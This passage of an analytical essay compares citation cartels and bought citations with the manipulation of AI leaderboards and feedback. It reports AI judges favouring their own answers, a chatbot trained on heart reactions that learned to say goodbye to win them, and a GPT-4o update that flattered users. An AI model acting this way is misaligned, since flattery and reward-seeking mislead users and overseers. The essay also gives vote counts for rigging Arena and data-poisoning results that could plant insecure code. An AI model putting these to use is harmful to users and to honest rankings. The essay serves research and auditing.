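The defence is fairly convincing on whether there was a trade. Davis called the arrangement a cartel, but he showed that the recipient's editors had written the reviews, not that the host journals had agreed to exchange citations. The hosts did gain a little, because nearly all the remaining references in each review were to the host journal's own recent papers, but the case fits one-way stacking better than a ring. The defence doesn't explain why a review of a medical field would draw nine-tenths of its references from two years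 of one journal. Two retractions followed that summer, possibly the first for citation manipulation, according to Retraction Watch's *A first?* (2012).

### The Brazilian ring

A case in Brazil the next year is much better evidence of reciprocity, because one of the organisers admitted it. Mauricio Rocha-e-Silva edited *Clinics*, a medical journal in São Paulo. According to Retraction Watch, from 2009 he and several other editors published articles with hundreds of references to papers in one another's journals. Each article avoided citing the journal it appeared in, so checks for excessive self-citation did not catch the scheme. A journalist who covered the story for *Nature* later wrote in a comment on The Scholarly Kitchen that four journals had published seven such review articles in 2011.

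Thomson Reuters suspended the JIFs of all four in June 2013, and Rocha-e-Silva lost his job as editor the next month. He said a few other journals had taken part and escaped punishment. *Clinics* retracted some of the articles. One was a survey of 80 recent papers from Brazilian medical journals, and the retraction notice described the survey as inadequate and without original results.

Rocha-e-Silva blamed the government agency that assesses Brazil's graduate programmes partly by the JIFs of the journals in which their students publish. According to Inside Higher Ed, he argued that researchers avoided Brazilian journals because they ranked poorly, and that the journals could not improve without better papers. Abel Packer, who directed the online library that carried the four journals, told Pesquisa FAPESP that the scheme was regrettable because these were quality journals (*Punishment for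 citation stacking*). He too criticised the near-obsessive dependence on the JIF.

This explains the motive well and supports the view that rewards cause gaming. It is weaker as a justification, because other Brazilian journals were in the same position and the ring made them look worse by comparison.

### Groups that cite one another for good reason

Unless someone confesses, a group's strange citation pattern may have an innocent explanation. In 2016 Thomson Reuters suspended *Applied Clinical Informatics*, which had supplied 39% of the citations that *Methods of Information in Medicine*, a journal from the same publisher, received in 2015. Of those citations, 86% were to papers from the two years that counted for the JIF.

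Davis found that four papers by two editors, who each sat on both journals' boards, strongly influenced the pattern. The papers analysed the two journals' recent articles and cited each one. The publisher said the effect on the JIF was unintentional. Davis replied that the editors could have listed the articles in an appendix, and that a similar study of the journal *PNAS* would need more than 8,000 references. The editors apologised and said that in future they would use an appendix or not publish such papers. We can tell from the figures that the papers distorted the JIF, but not whether anyone planned it.

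A reader of Davis's post pointed out that specialist journals naturally cite themselves often. Thomson Reuters had also dropped an environmental science journal whose self-citation rate had reached 40%. The reader looked up a highly cited paper from the journal, on landslides in Korea, and found that many of the papers citing it came from the same journal but all seemed relevant.

In an even clearer example from Kojaku and colleagues, two crystallography journals cited a single paper in a third journal 594 times. Without the group's citations to that paper, the third journal's JIF would have been 22% lower. The paper described widely used software, and the two journals required authors who used the software to cite it. The authors were only acknowledging their tools, even though the pattern looks like extreme stacking.

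A single person can also make a group of journals look like a cartel. Kojaku and colleagues used a computer search to find 159 groups with unusually heavy internal citation that had never been suspended. In 93 of them, a single paper or author supplied more than a fifth of the internal citations. Some of these people may well have been gaming the count, but they could do it without partners.

### Mathematicians and their universities

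A citation ring can also benefit its members' employers, since universities gain prestige from highly cited staff. Clarivate publishes an annual list of Highly Cited Researchers, drawn from those whose papers rank in the top 1% by citations for their field and year. It left mathematics out in 2023, explaining that mathematicians publish and cite relatively little, so small increases distort the results and make manipulation easier.

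Suppose ten mathematicians each write three papers a year, and each paper cites one chosen work by every other member of the group. Each chosen work then gains 27 citations a year, three from each of nine colleagues. That might lift it into the top 1% in a branch of mathematics with few citations, but it would hardly matter in a field where leading papers receive hundreds. *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (2026) adds that such low citation counts make it hard to distinguish inflation from real quality or chance.

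Two months after Clarivate's decision, Michele Catanzaro reported in *Science* on an unpublished analysis of citation cartels in mathematics. The article, as quoted by Simanaitis (2024), describes cliques in China, Saudi Arabia and elsewhere whose members churned out poor papers that repeatedly cited their colleagues. Some of their universities produced more highly cited mathematics papers each year than Stanford or Princeton, although they appeared to have no mathematics department. Cameron Neylon, an expert on publishing quoted in The Hammock Papers' *Highly-Cited* (2024), said a move in the rankings could earn or cost a university tens of millions of dollars.

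Clarivate's explanation also contains the best defence of some of these mathematicians. It describes mathematics as a highly divided field with only a few people working on each topic, who will naturally cite one another. That can explain dense citation within a specialty, but it doesn't explain well how a university with no mathematics department overtook Princeton.

According to *Black market in science*, China Medical University in Taiwan had more highly cited mathematicians than any other institution in 2019, although it had no mathematics programme. A citation ring could produce that result, but a university can also rise in such a count by persuading researchers who are already highly cited to list it as their employer.

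Clarivate's David Pendlebury later told Retraction Watch that one topic had come to dominate the mathematics list, with "all the markings of people gaming" (*Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers*, 2025). Clarivate restored the category in 2025 after changing its checks. The public evidence makes organised citation in mathematics very likely, but it doesn't show which researchers agreed to trade citations and which just worked on a fashionable topic.

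### Citations for sale

Researchers who have no partners can buy citations. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues tested this by inventing a scientist at a fictional university and having ChatGPT write 20 papers in the scientist's name. They then paid $300 for 50 citations from a company that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster". The citations appeared in five papers within about 40 days.

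Four of the five papers were in the same special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry, although the invented scientist worked on fake news. Two of the papers cited none of their listed references in the text. All five contained the same 18 references to another researcher's work, so the company also seemed to serve several customers at once.

The invented scientist could not have returned the favour, so the citations were bought rather than swapped. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that self-citation and citation cartels leave a pattern in the citation network, whereas the payment for a bought citation happens outside it. This one purchase shows that citations can be bought, but not how many scientists buy them.

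The market for citations seems to be growing. Paper mills now offer packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations, according to *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the publishers' association ALPSP. ALPSP suggests AI may be driving the change, because authors who can get a chatbot to write a paper no longer need to pay a mill for one.

AI also makes it easier to produce the papers that carry the citations. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes a network that used language models to reword genuine research and posted the results as preprints with added references. According to Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*, the researchers who gained most from those references denied any involvement and said they had reported the fake articles themselves. They may be telling the truth, since anyone can cite someone else's work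 without permission. Someone who benefits from a false citation or vote did not necessarily arrange it.

### A bettor's claim about Arena

People who bet on Arena's ranking have a reason to cast false votes even if nobody offers them anything in return. Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on March 31* reports that 2,210 people traded $936,000 in March 2025 on which company would lead Chatbot Arena at the end of the month. By 2026, trading on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June had reached $1.81 million, according to Struct's *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year*.

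Someone rigging a bet only has to change the ranking when the market settles, whereas a journal editor has to inflate the citation count for a whole year. The March 2025 market broke ties alphabetically, so a Google supporter would have needed only to bring Google level with xAI.

In 2025 a bettor claimed in an online forum to have swayed Arena's votes and made more than $10,000 on two of these markets. The bettor suspected that companies such as Google were doing the same, which a Google employee denied. Arena's operators disputed the bettor's claim, saying that a simple script could not get past their defences and that the site could discard suspicious votes without the attacker noticing. The forum then removed the post, reportedly at the operators' request.

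Critics pointed out that the operators described their defences in general but did not say they had found and discarded these particular votes. The criticism is fair, but the bettor's profit doesn't prove much either, since the favoured model might have led anyway. Nobody has publicly settled the matter. Arena's developers have also worked with Huang and colleagues on stronger defences against coordinated voting, but that work does not show whether this bettor's votes counted.

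Even if the claim is true, the bettor did not need a ring. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models the general problem, in which people first bet and then take actions that help decide the result. A bettor who votes profits from their own vote, much as someone who buys a citation profits from their own payment. Two people who bet on the same AI model would also want the same result, so neither would have to promise the other anything, though each might prefer to let the other do the voting.

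### Could AI companies trade votes?

Two companies could ask their employees to vote for each other's models against a third company's. Both would gain on the third, but the arrangement would be harder to maintain than a citation ring because neither company could see how the other's employees had voted, whereas editors can count the citations their journals receive.

The companies would also have less to gain from a trade. In the three-journal example, every member's JIF rose by 0.4. On Arena, each vote for one model counts against another, and only one company can hold first place. Companies further down might find a trade more attractive, but no known case involves such a trade.

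### Bought stars on GitHub

On GitHub, the site where programmers share software, users can give a project a star, and many people treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. Stars are easy to trade because they are public. Two programmers can promise to star each other's projects and then check that both have done it.

The best-documented abuse, however, is closer to citation selling. In *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) searched the site's records from 2019 to 2024 for abnormal patterns of starring. They found that suspected fake stars rose sharply in 2024 and that most promoted short-lived projects that spread malicious software. For the other projects, fake stars seemed to attract real attention for less than two months and then became a burden.

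People who distribute malware need many stars quickly, not a lasting reputation or friends who will support their next project, so buying stars is more practical for them than joining a ring. The stars are only suspected fakes, because a pattern of starring does not show who paid. Still, the episode shows that a market for false endorsements can grow large among people who have no relationship with one another, which is a useful warning for AI feedback.

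### AI judges that favour their own work

Researchers have repeatedly found that AI models used as judges tend to favour their own answers over equally good ones by people or other models. This is the closest thing in AI to self-citation, but while a scholar may be seeking promotion, a model may favour its own answer merely because it would make the same choices again.

A developer might try to correct for this by using judges from several companies, but that can create something like a ring. Suppose companies A, B and C each supply a judge to a panel that decides by majority. When two answers are equally good, each judge picks its own company's answer 80% of the time, and chooses at random if neither answer is from its company. If the panel compares answers from A and B, the two biases cancel out and each company wins half the time. But D, a fourth company with no judge on the panel, would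 lose to each of the other three 65% of the time, even though its answers were just as good.

The three companies would rise together and push D down, as the members of a citation ring do to other journals. This would happen without any judge favouring another company's model and without anyone agreeing to it. If a developer then trained new models on the panel's verdicts, it would reward whatever made answers resemble those of A, B and C.

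Real reciprocity between AI judges would require a judge to recognise another model's work, score it generously because that model had been generous before, and have some reason to expect the same treatment later. A judge's preference for its own answers involves none of that, but it can lead a group of judges to produce biased endorsements without any agreement between them. This is a more immediate problem for developers who use AI judges.

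### What would settle the question

An independent auditor could probably resolve the Arena dispute. The bettor would have to supply the dates, accounts and network addresses used, and Arena its records of those votes, including any it discarded. The auditor could recalculate the ranking without the votes and see whether the order would have changed when the bet settled. If Arena had already excluded them, the operators would be right about this attack, though not necessarily about others.

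To look for organised trades, the auditor could find voters who consistently favour one company's model and check how they vote when that model isn't in the battle. If voters who favour model A also choose model B over other models far more often than the public does, they might simply like similar answers. The evidence of a trade would be stronger if B's supporters did the same for A, if both groups started at about the same time, and if one group stopped soon after the other did.

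Researchers could test AI judges more directly by asking models from several companies to score the same answers in repeated rounds, while people grade the answers separately. In half the trials, each judge would be told which company's model wrote each answer and what score that company's judge had supposedly given the current judge's own answers in the previous round. The researchers would assign those earlier scores at random, so they would be unrelated to quality. If judges then gave higher marks to models whose judges had supposedly been generous to them, they would be returning favours. If they favoured only their own answers, whatever the earlier scores, the bias would be equivalent to self-citation.

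## How many false endorsements does it take to change a result?

A bettor acting alone can profit from false votes only if they can cast enough to change Arena's ranking. The number needed depends mainly on how close the models' scores are and how many honest votes the models already have. A similar rule applies to citations, where the number is easier to calculate.

### Small journals and large ones

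Every citation in the two-year window adds the same amount to the numerator of the Journal Impact Factor (JIF), so:

Extra citations needed = desired rise in JIF × articles and reviews in the denominator

| Articles and reviews in two years | Extra citations to raise the JIF by 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 10 |
| 150 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 200 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 |

One review article with a long reference list could supply enough citations for any of the first three journals. The 541 citations that raised the JIF of *Cell Transplantation* by 2.12 would have raised the JIF of a journal with 5,000 articles and reviews by only 0.11. A few authors can therefore raise a small journal's JIF substantially but a large journal's very little.

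The company that sold citations to Ibrahim and colleagues charged $6 each. At that price, a rise of 0.2 would cost the smallest journal in the table $60 and the largest $6,000, though the company was selling to a researcher and might charge a journal a different price.

### Votes in a close contest

Suppose two models have been compared in 10,000 battles without a tie, and the leader is 2 rating points ahead. A 2-point gap means the leader wins about 50.29% of the time, so it has 5,029 votes and its rival has 4,971. Another 58 votes for the rival would bring it level. The table repeats this calculation for other gaps and vote totals.

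| Votes between the two models | Extra votes to erase a 2-point lead | Extra votes to erase a 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 58 | 288 |
| 100,000 | 576 | 2,878 |

In late November 2026, the first-place model led the second-place model by 11 points. If the two had been compared 10,000 times, about 317 extra votes for second place would erase that lead.

New models' ratings are the easiest to move. Arena lists a public model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. If a model had won 500 and lost 500 against equally strong opponents, 30 false wins would raise its rating by about 10 points. After another 9,000 honest votes, evenly split, only about 1 point of that gain would remain. This supports the operators' argument about fresh votes, although a bet may pay out before the rating is corrected.

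### How votes on two models can move a third

The sums above treat two models in isolation, but Arena fits all the ratings together, so a false vote can also help a model that wasn't in the battle. In an example with four models that have very few opponents, B's rating stays at 1,000 because only the gaps between ratings are meaningful and the software needs one fixed point to measure from.

| Model | Record before the false votes | Rating before | Rating after 30 false votes for A over B |
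|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 wins and 500 losses against B | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| B | Fixed reference | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C | 500 wins and 500 losses against A | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| D | 507 wins and 493 losses against B | 1,005 | 1,005 |

C overtakes D although nobody has cast a new vote on either. The software's only information about C is that it is as good as A, so when A's rating rises, C's must rise too.

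Real models have many opponents, so a vote on two other models usually has a much smaller effect on a given model. But there are many more battles without that model than with it. In a simulation by Min and colleagues, rigged votes on other models lifted the target models by five or six places on average, even though the targets appeared in none of the new battles. So a supporter who rarely meets a favourite model can still help it, if they can recognise the other models.

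### Simulated vote rigging

Researchers have added false votes to copies of Arena's past records to estimate how many an attacker would need to change a result. They did not rig votes on the live site.

Huang and colleagues based their simulation on about 1.7 million past votes. The simulated attacker recognised the target model 95% of the time, voted for or against it when it seemed to be present, and otherwise abstained. The researchers counted both the votes the attacker cast and the battles it entered, including those in which it abstained.

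| Change in rank | False votes | Battles entered |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third to second | 903 | 60,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues say that changing the ranking takes roughly a thousand votes. That is about right for most one-place moves within the top five, but not all. Of the eight possible moves, up or down, six took fewer than 1,000 votes and the others took 1,236 and 3,125. Pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took the most, probably because it already had 77,509 votes, compared with 14,514 for the leader.

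They estimated that the attack would cost about $440 if the site had no defences, nearly all of it for preparing software to recognise the target. Arena has always had some defences, so that figure is a minimum. As of January 2025, its developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

Min and colleagues also worked from about 1.7 million votes, covering 129 models. In the scenario most favourable to the attacker, the attacker recognised every model and could vote in every battle, including those without the target model. On average, target models that began in 92nd place gained 5 places with 5,000 rigged votes, 10 with 20,000 and 22 with 50,000. When the attacker voted only in battles that included the target, the gains were 1, 5 and 13 places.

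The two teams count votes differently, which is why these results look inconsistent with a thousand votes for one place. Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker enters as a vote, while Huang and colleagues call each of those battles an interaction. If a site draws evenly from 129 models, a given model appears in 2 of every 129 battles, or about 1.55%. The 696 votes that took a model from second to first therefore required 45,000 battles, which Min and colleagues would count as 45,000 votes. By Huang and colleagues' method, the 5,000 votes reported by Min and colleagues would be about 78.

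Min and colleagues say in their abstract that hundreds of new votes can improve a model's ranking. The smallest number in their detailed results is 5,000, so "hundreds" probably describes the first one or two places gained by a model whose rivals have similar scores. Models higher in the ranking rose much more slowly. When they tested their strategies on 22 other models, many of them near the top, even the best strategies raised the models by only about two places on average, and the fourth-placed model did not move.

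They also tested two things that might protect a real ranking. Adding 100,000 honest votes alongside the rigged ones reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place. The attacker's mistakes in identifying models had a larger effect. When the attacker could not identify the models in half the battles, the average gain fell from 10 places to between 4 and 6. Hiding the models' identities therefore seems to protect a ranking better than attracting more voters.

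### More votes help, but only in proportion

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer simulation on about 100,000 Arena votes and 55 models. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 false votes, or 2% of the total. With up to 10,000 false votes, 23 of the models could gain more than ten places. Models just below a cluster with slightly higher ratings were the easiest to lift, since a small rating increase took them past several rivals.

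The number of false votes needed rose roughly in proportion to the number of honest ones. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so a campaign that took 2,000 votes in the simulation might take about 100,000 there. That would be a lot of work for one bettor, though perhaps not for a company. Some of Arena's specialised rankings, such as those for code and search, have only about as many votes as the simulation, so they would be much easier to change.

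Arena's main ranking is harder to move than its specialised rankings, just as a large journal's JIF is harder to move than a small one's. But a small journal's JIF stays easy to move however long the journal has existed, because it covers only two years of papers, while a model's rank on Arena becomes harder to move as its votes accumulate.

In their main results, Fleisig and colleagues assumed that the attacker could identify the models, and they did not try to get false votes past the live site's defences. All three simulations therefore show how sensitive the ranking is to false votes once they are counted, but not how many the site would count.

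### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can also depend on a handful of votes without anyone trying to manipulate it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the top-ranked model. Their team, from MIT and IBM, is separate from the one that made the thousand-vote estimate. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two, or about 0.003%, put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another.

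Both votes were upsets in which the second-placed version lost, once to the model in 43rd place and once to the model in 45th. Upsets have a large effect on a Bradley-Terry score. A loss to an opponent rated 400 points lower outweighs about ten wins against the same opponent.

This result shows statistical fragility, not fraud, and both voters may have been honest. The researchers searched for the most influential votes among about 1.65 billion possible pairs. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly have changed nothing, and an outsider can't normally delete other people's votes. The sensible conclusion is that the top two models were too close to separate, and a buyer should not have paid more for the first than for the second.

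Huang, Shen and colleagues found similar fragility in a basketball ranking calculated the same way as the chatbot rankings. Removing 17 of 109,892 results would change the top team. Chatbot rankings based on AI judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on human judges.

MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 prepared questions, was the hardest to change of the AI rankings the researchers tested. Changing which model came first required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements, or 2.74%. The researchers suggest that the ranking was more robust because it used experts and carefully chosen questions. This is plausible, but MT-bench compared only six models, and its top two may have been further apart.

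### Adding, changing and removing votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the search to adding or reversing votes. On the same 57,477 votes, they could change the leader by reversing three or adding nine. Adding votes is closer to what a real attacker could do, but these nine were ideal choices. Arena draws the pairs at random, so an attacker would have to wait a long time for the right ones to come up.

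Their method needed to remove five votes where the MIT and IBM team's had needed to remove two. Both methods use shortcuts because checking every combination would take too long, so removing that many votes is enough to change the result, but a smaller set might also work.

They then set a stricter test, in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by more than the margins of error on their ratings. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. For example, reversing one vote swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but it took 12 reversals to pass the stricter test. Readers who treat models with overlapping margins as tied would be much harder to fool, though a bet or an advertisement usually depends only on the order.

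Decisions about which models to include can change a ranking more than a few votes can. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and all its battles, 28 of the others changed rank, one by ten places. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or excluding one family of models could shift an unrelated model by up to four places. Retiring an old model for good reasons may therefore reorder a ranking more than a small group of dishonest voters could.

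### Dishonest feedback in training

False feedback can also change how a model behaves, and here the total amount of honest feedback may offer much less protection. In experiments published in 2024, Tim Baumgärtner and other researchers manipulated models by falsifying 1 to 5% of the preference data. According to Hillel and colleagues, such experiments typically assumed that the attacker controlled both the questions and the answers, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do.

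Hillel and colleagues studied what an ordinary user could achieve by rating a model's answers. They worked mainly with Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained further on a mix of dishonest ratings and ordinary feedback. The table shows how often the model chose or produced the false or harmful content after training on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them dishonest.

| Type of content | Choosing between two answers | Answering an open question |
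|---|---|---|
| False facts about an invented animal | 51% to 65% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

The model went from choosing the false statements about the animal 5% of the time to choosing them 51% of the time. That is a large change, but random guessing between two answers would give about the same figure, so 51% does not indicate a firm belief. The result for code is more worrying in practice, since people usually ask a chatbot to write code rather than to choose between two versions. Insecure code may have been easier to encourage because the model could already write it, whereas the invented animal was new.

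The number of dishonest ratings mattered more than their share of the total. In the test with financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time without any dishonest training. After 100 dishonest ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the dishonest ratings all pushed in one direction, while the ordinary ones were about other subjects and did little to counteract them. For example, ratings of recipes and letters would not correct a false claim about the stock market.

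This is an important difference from Arena, where honest votes on the same models directly counteract false ones. As with the citation-trained judge, false examples do more harm when they all reinforce the same pattern.

### How far the training results reach

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer the factual questions in its own words. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were dishonest, only 16% of its answers contained the false content. One dishonest user could not normally supply anywhere near half of all feedback, so these experiments don't show that a few people could easily make a chatbot repeat any falsehood they liked.

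Hillel and colleagues also repeated the invented-animal experiment with direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on pairs of answers. They report effects of 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open answers, and describe these as comparable to the earlier results. The effects look considerably weaker, but they do suggest that the problem is not confined to one training method.

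The main experiments used small models and did not filter out suspicious feedback before training. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have protections they could not evaluate. A developer can also give users' reactions little weight, as Meta did with hearts. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on a leading commercial model with its usual filters in place, so the results are best read as a warning about unfiltered feedback.

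Scale alone may not solve the problem. Hillel and colleagues cite 2025 work by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, who also found that the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the training data. If the same holds for user feedback in large models, a company with a hundred times as many honest users would not be a hundred times safer.

### What would settle the question

Anyone can recalculate a journal's impact factor leaving out suspicious citations, because the references are public. Phil Davis did this for *Cell Transplantation* without the journal's help. To measure how false votes and user feedback change a result, researchers would need to test live systems with the operator's consent. Fleisig and colleagues have called for such tests on live rankings.

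Arena could let an approved team cast a fixed number of false votes through the ordinary site. It would exclude those votes from the public ranking and calculate a private ranking that included the ones its defences missed. The difference between the two rankings would show how far the false votes had moved the target model, and the number of votes rejected would show how well the defences worked. The team could repeat the test on the main ranking and a smaller one, with a new model and an established one, and measure how quickly honest votes reduced the effect.

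AI developers could run a similar test on private copies of their largest models, using harmless invented facts and their normal filters. They would need to vary the numbers of dishonest and honest ratings separately, for example by training one copy on 100 dishonest ratings among 10,000 and another on 100 among a million. If both copies learned the false facts equally well, more honest users would be no defence. If the second copy learned them much less well, it would be sound to rely on honest users outnumbering dishonest ones, at least for that kind of falsehood. The developers should test with open questions as well as multiple choice, since the small models often chose a false answer that they would not give unprompted.

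## Does the signal degrade when everyone keeps to the rules?

Approval can become a poor guide to quality even if every vote is honest. People like an answer for several reasons, such as its accuracy, warmth and layout, and a vote doesn't record which of them mattered. When nobody is trying to win votes, these qualities often go together, so the better answer usually wins. But when a developer trains a model on votes, or releases whichever version gets the most, the qualities that win approval most easily are likely to increase first.

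### Training a chatbot to win hearts

Meta's work with heart reactions provides the clearest measurements. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million of the chatbot's messages, 100,000 of which had received a heart, to predict how likely a user was to give a message a heart. They first tested it on ten versions of the chatbot not trained to win hearts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the hearts users gave, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

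They then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and assigned users to them at random. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

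The gain of 97 hearts at the lower weight is uncertain, with an error range of about 7 to 187. The gain of 280 at the higher weight is much more certain. Safety scores fell by similar amounts at both weights.

Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned this pattern, and training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, the chatbot trained at the higher weight said goodbye after every message. In another example, a heart-trained chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

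But the goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. At the higher weight, the chatbot said "bye" in about 20,800 more messages per million. If those messages earned the usual one extra heart per thousand, they would account for about 21 of the 280 additional hearts. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, since the largest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. A developer who noticed and removed the goodbyes would leave most of the effect in place.

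It is harder to say whether the cheerful tone made the chatbot worse. The helpfulness scores came from a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices. Those scores are also an imperfect measure, and Meta wanted to use hearts because annotators and users may disagree. Reward scores also have no natural zero, so a 16% fall doesn't mean that 16% of answers got worse. Still, almost anyone would call it a failure to end a conversation with someone who has just said hello, and the claim in the paper's introduction that hearts rose "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" is a generous description of the version with the 28% gain.

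The reward model correctly predicted that hearts would rise. Han and colleagues also found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, yet training harder for hearts lowered the helpfulness score. A high correlation among ordinary chatbots is therefore weak evidence of what will happen once a developer starts training for the signal.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

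The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main reward and 0.5 higher on predicted thumbs-up. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the flattering answer ends up 0.13 behind, so training discourages flattery. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it ends up 0.08 ahead, so training encourages it. A developer can therefore cause training to encourage flattery by changing the weights, even if people vote the same way as before.

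These weights are invented because OpenAI's account doesn't include any. OpenAI also changed the chatbot's memory and used fresher data in the same update, and it suspects that changes that each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. Its account is therefore good evidence that thumbs-up data can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much the data contributed here.

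OpenAI's checks had the same weakness as the training. The company tried the new model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers and how much they used the chatbot. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on all of these. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It launched the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

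### Why the best of ten scores is too high

A company can also take advantage of honest votes without training on them, by testing several private versions of a model on Arena and releasing only the one that scores best. To find out how common this was, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta on the main site, with all of Meta's appearing in the month before it released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the site's image ranking, for a total of 43. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker, and they omit any variant that never appeared in the sample.

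Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1200. After 1,000 votes each, a copy's measured rating will typically be about 11 points too high or too low by chance. The ten ratings will average close to 1200, but the company reports only the highest, which will be about 17 points too high on average. The table gives this expected error for other cases, assuming equally strong opponents and no ties.

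| Identical copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

Testing more copies increases the error, though more and more slowly. Collecting four times as many votes halves it.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's image models to Arena's live site without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

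Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, and it answers the complaint that the ratings are inconsistent. But a company can benefit from noise if it can discard the lower score, so the reply doesn't answer the complaint about selection.

### How much of the gain is luck?

The size of the advantage is less clear. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points from testing ten variants in their summary of findings, but at about 50 points from twenty in their main text. Both figures depend on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. The best of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65. Luck alone would produce that much spread only if each variant had received about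 30 votes, but Arena collects at least 1,000.

Most of a 100-point gain would therefore have to come from real differences between the variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting Arena's reply, makes this objection, arguing that the simulation confuses choosing a lucky score with choosing a better model, and that helping a company find its best model "is part of a benchmark's job". Arena estimates that luck accounts for about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table for 50 copies and 3,000 votes.

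Arena seems right that luck adds much less than 100 points and that new votes reduce the effect. If a company tests ten identical copies with 1,000 votes each and the winner then receives 2,000 more, the expected error falls from 17 points to about 6. An error of that size can still matter near the top of the ranking.

The disagreement about the rest of the gain is harder to settle with statistics. Picking the variant with the most votes is a crude form of training on votes. If the variants differ in how well they solve problems, the company will probably release a more capable model. If they differ mainly in how friendly they sound, it will release a friendlier one. Collecting new votes would correct for luck in that model's rating, but the rating would still be higher because the new voters also prefer friendliness.

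Willison adds that the unpublished scores would have been useful to everyone else. A reader who knew that the second-placed model was the best of 27 would take its rank less seriously. Arena defended its policy by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison replies that a company can still use the scores to choose which model to release.

### The Llama 4 that people voted for

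Meta's Llama 4 is the best example of a model that suited Arena's voters better than its later users. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users then noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers seen in the battles.

Meta had openly labelled the version experimental, but in the statement that Willison reproduced, Arena's operators said that Meta's interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Whether Meta kept to the rules is therefore debatable, but it reached second place on votes that were presumably sincere.

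The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the drop in rank doesn't measure the effect of style alone. Anecdotes also suggest that votes can diverge from usefulness. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, became suspicious when a Gemini model led the ranking by a wide margin, although he had found it worse than lower-ranked models. He also noticed small models with little knowledge of the world near the top.

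### What Arena allows in 2026

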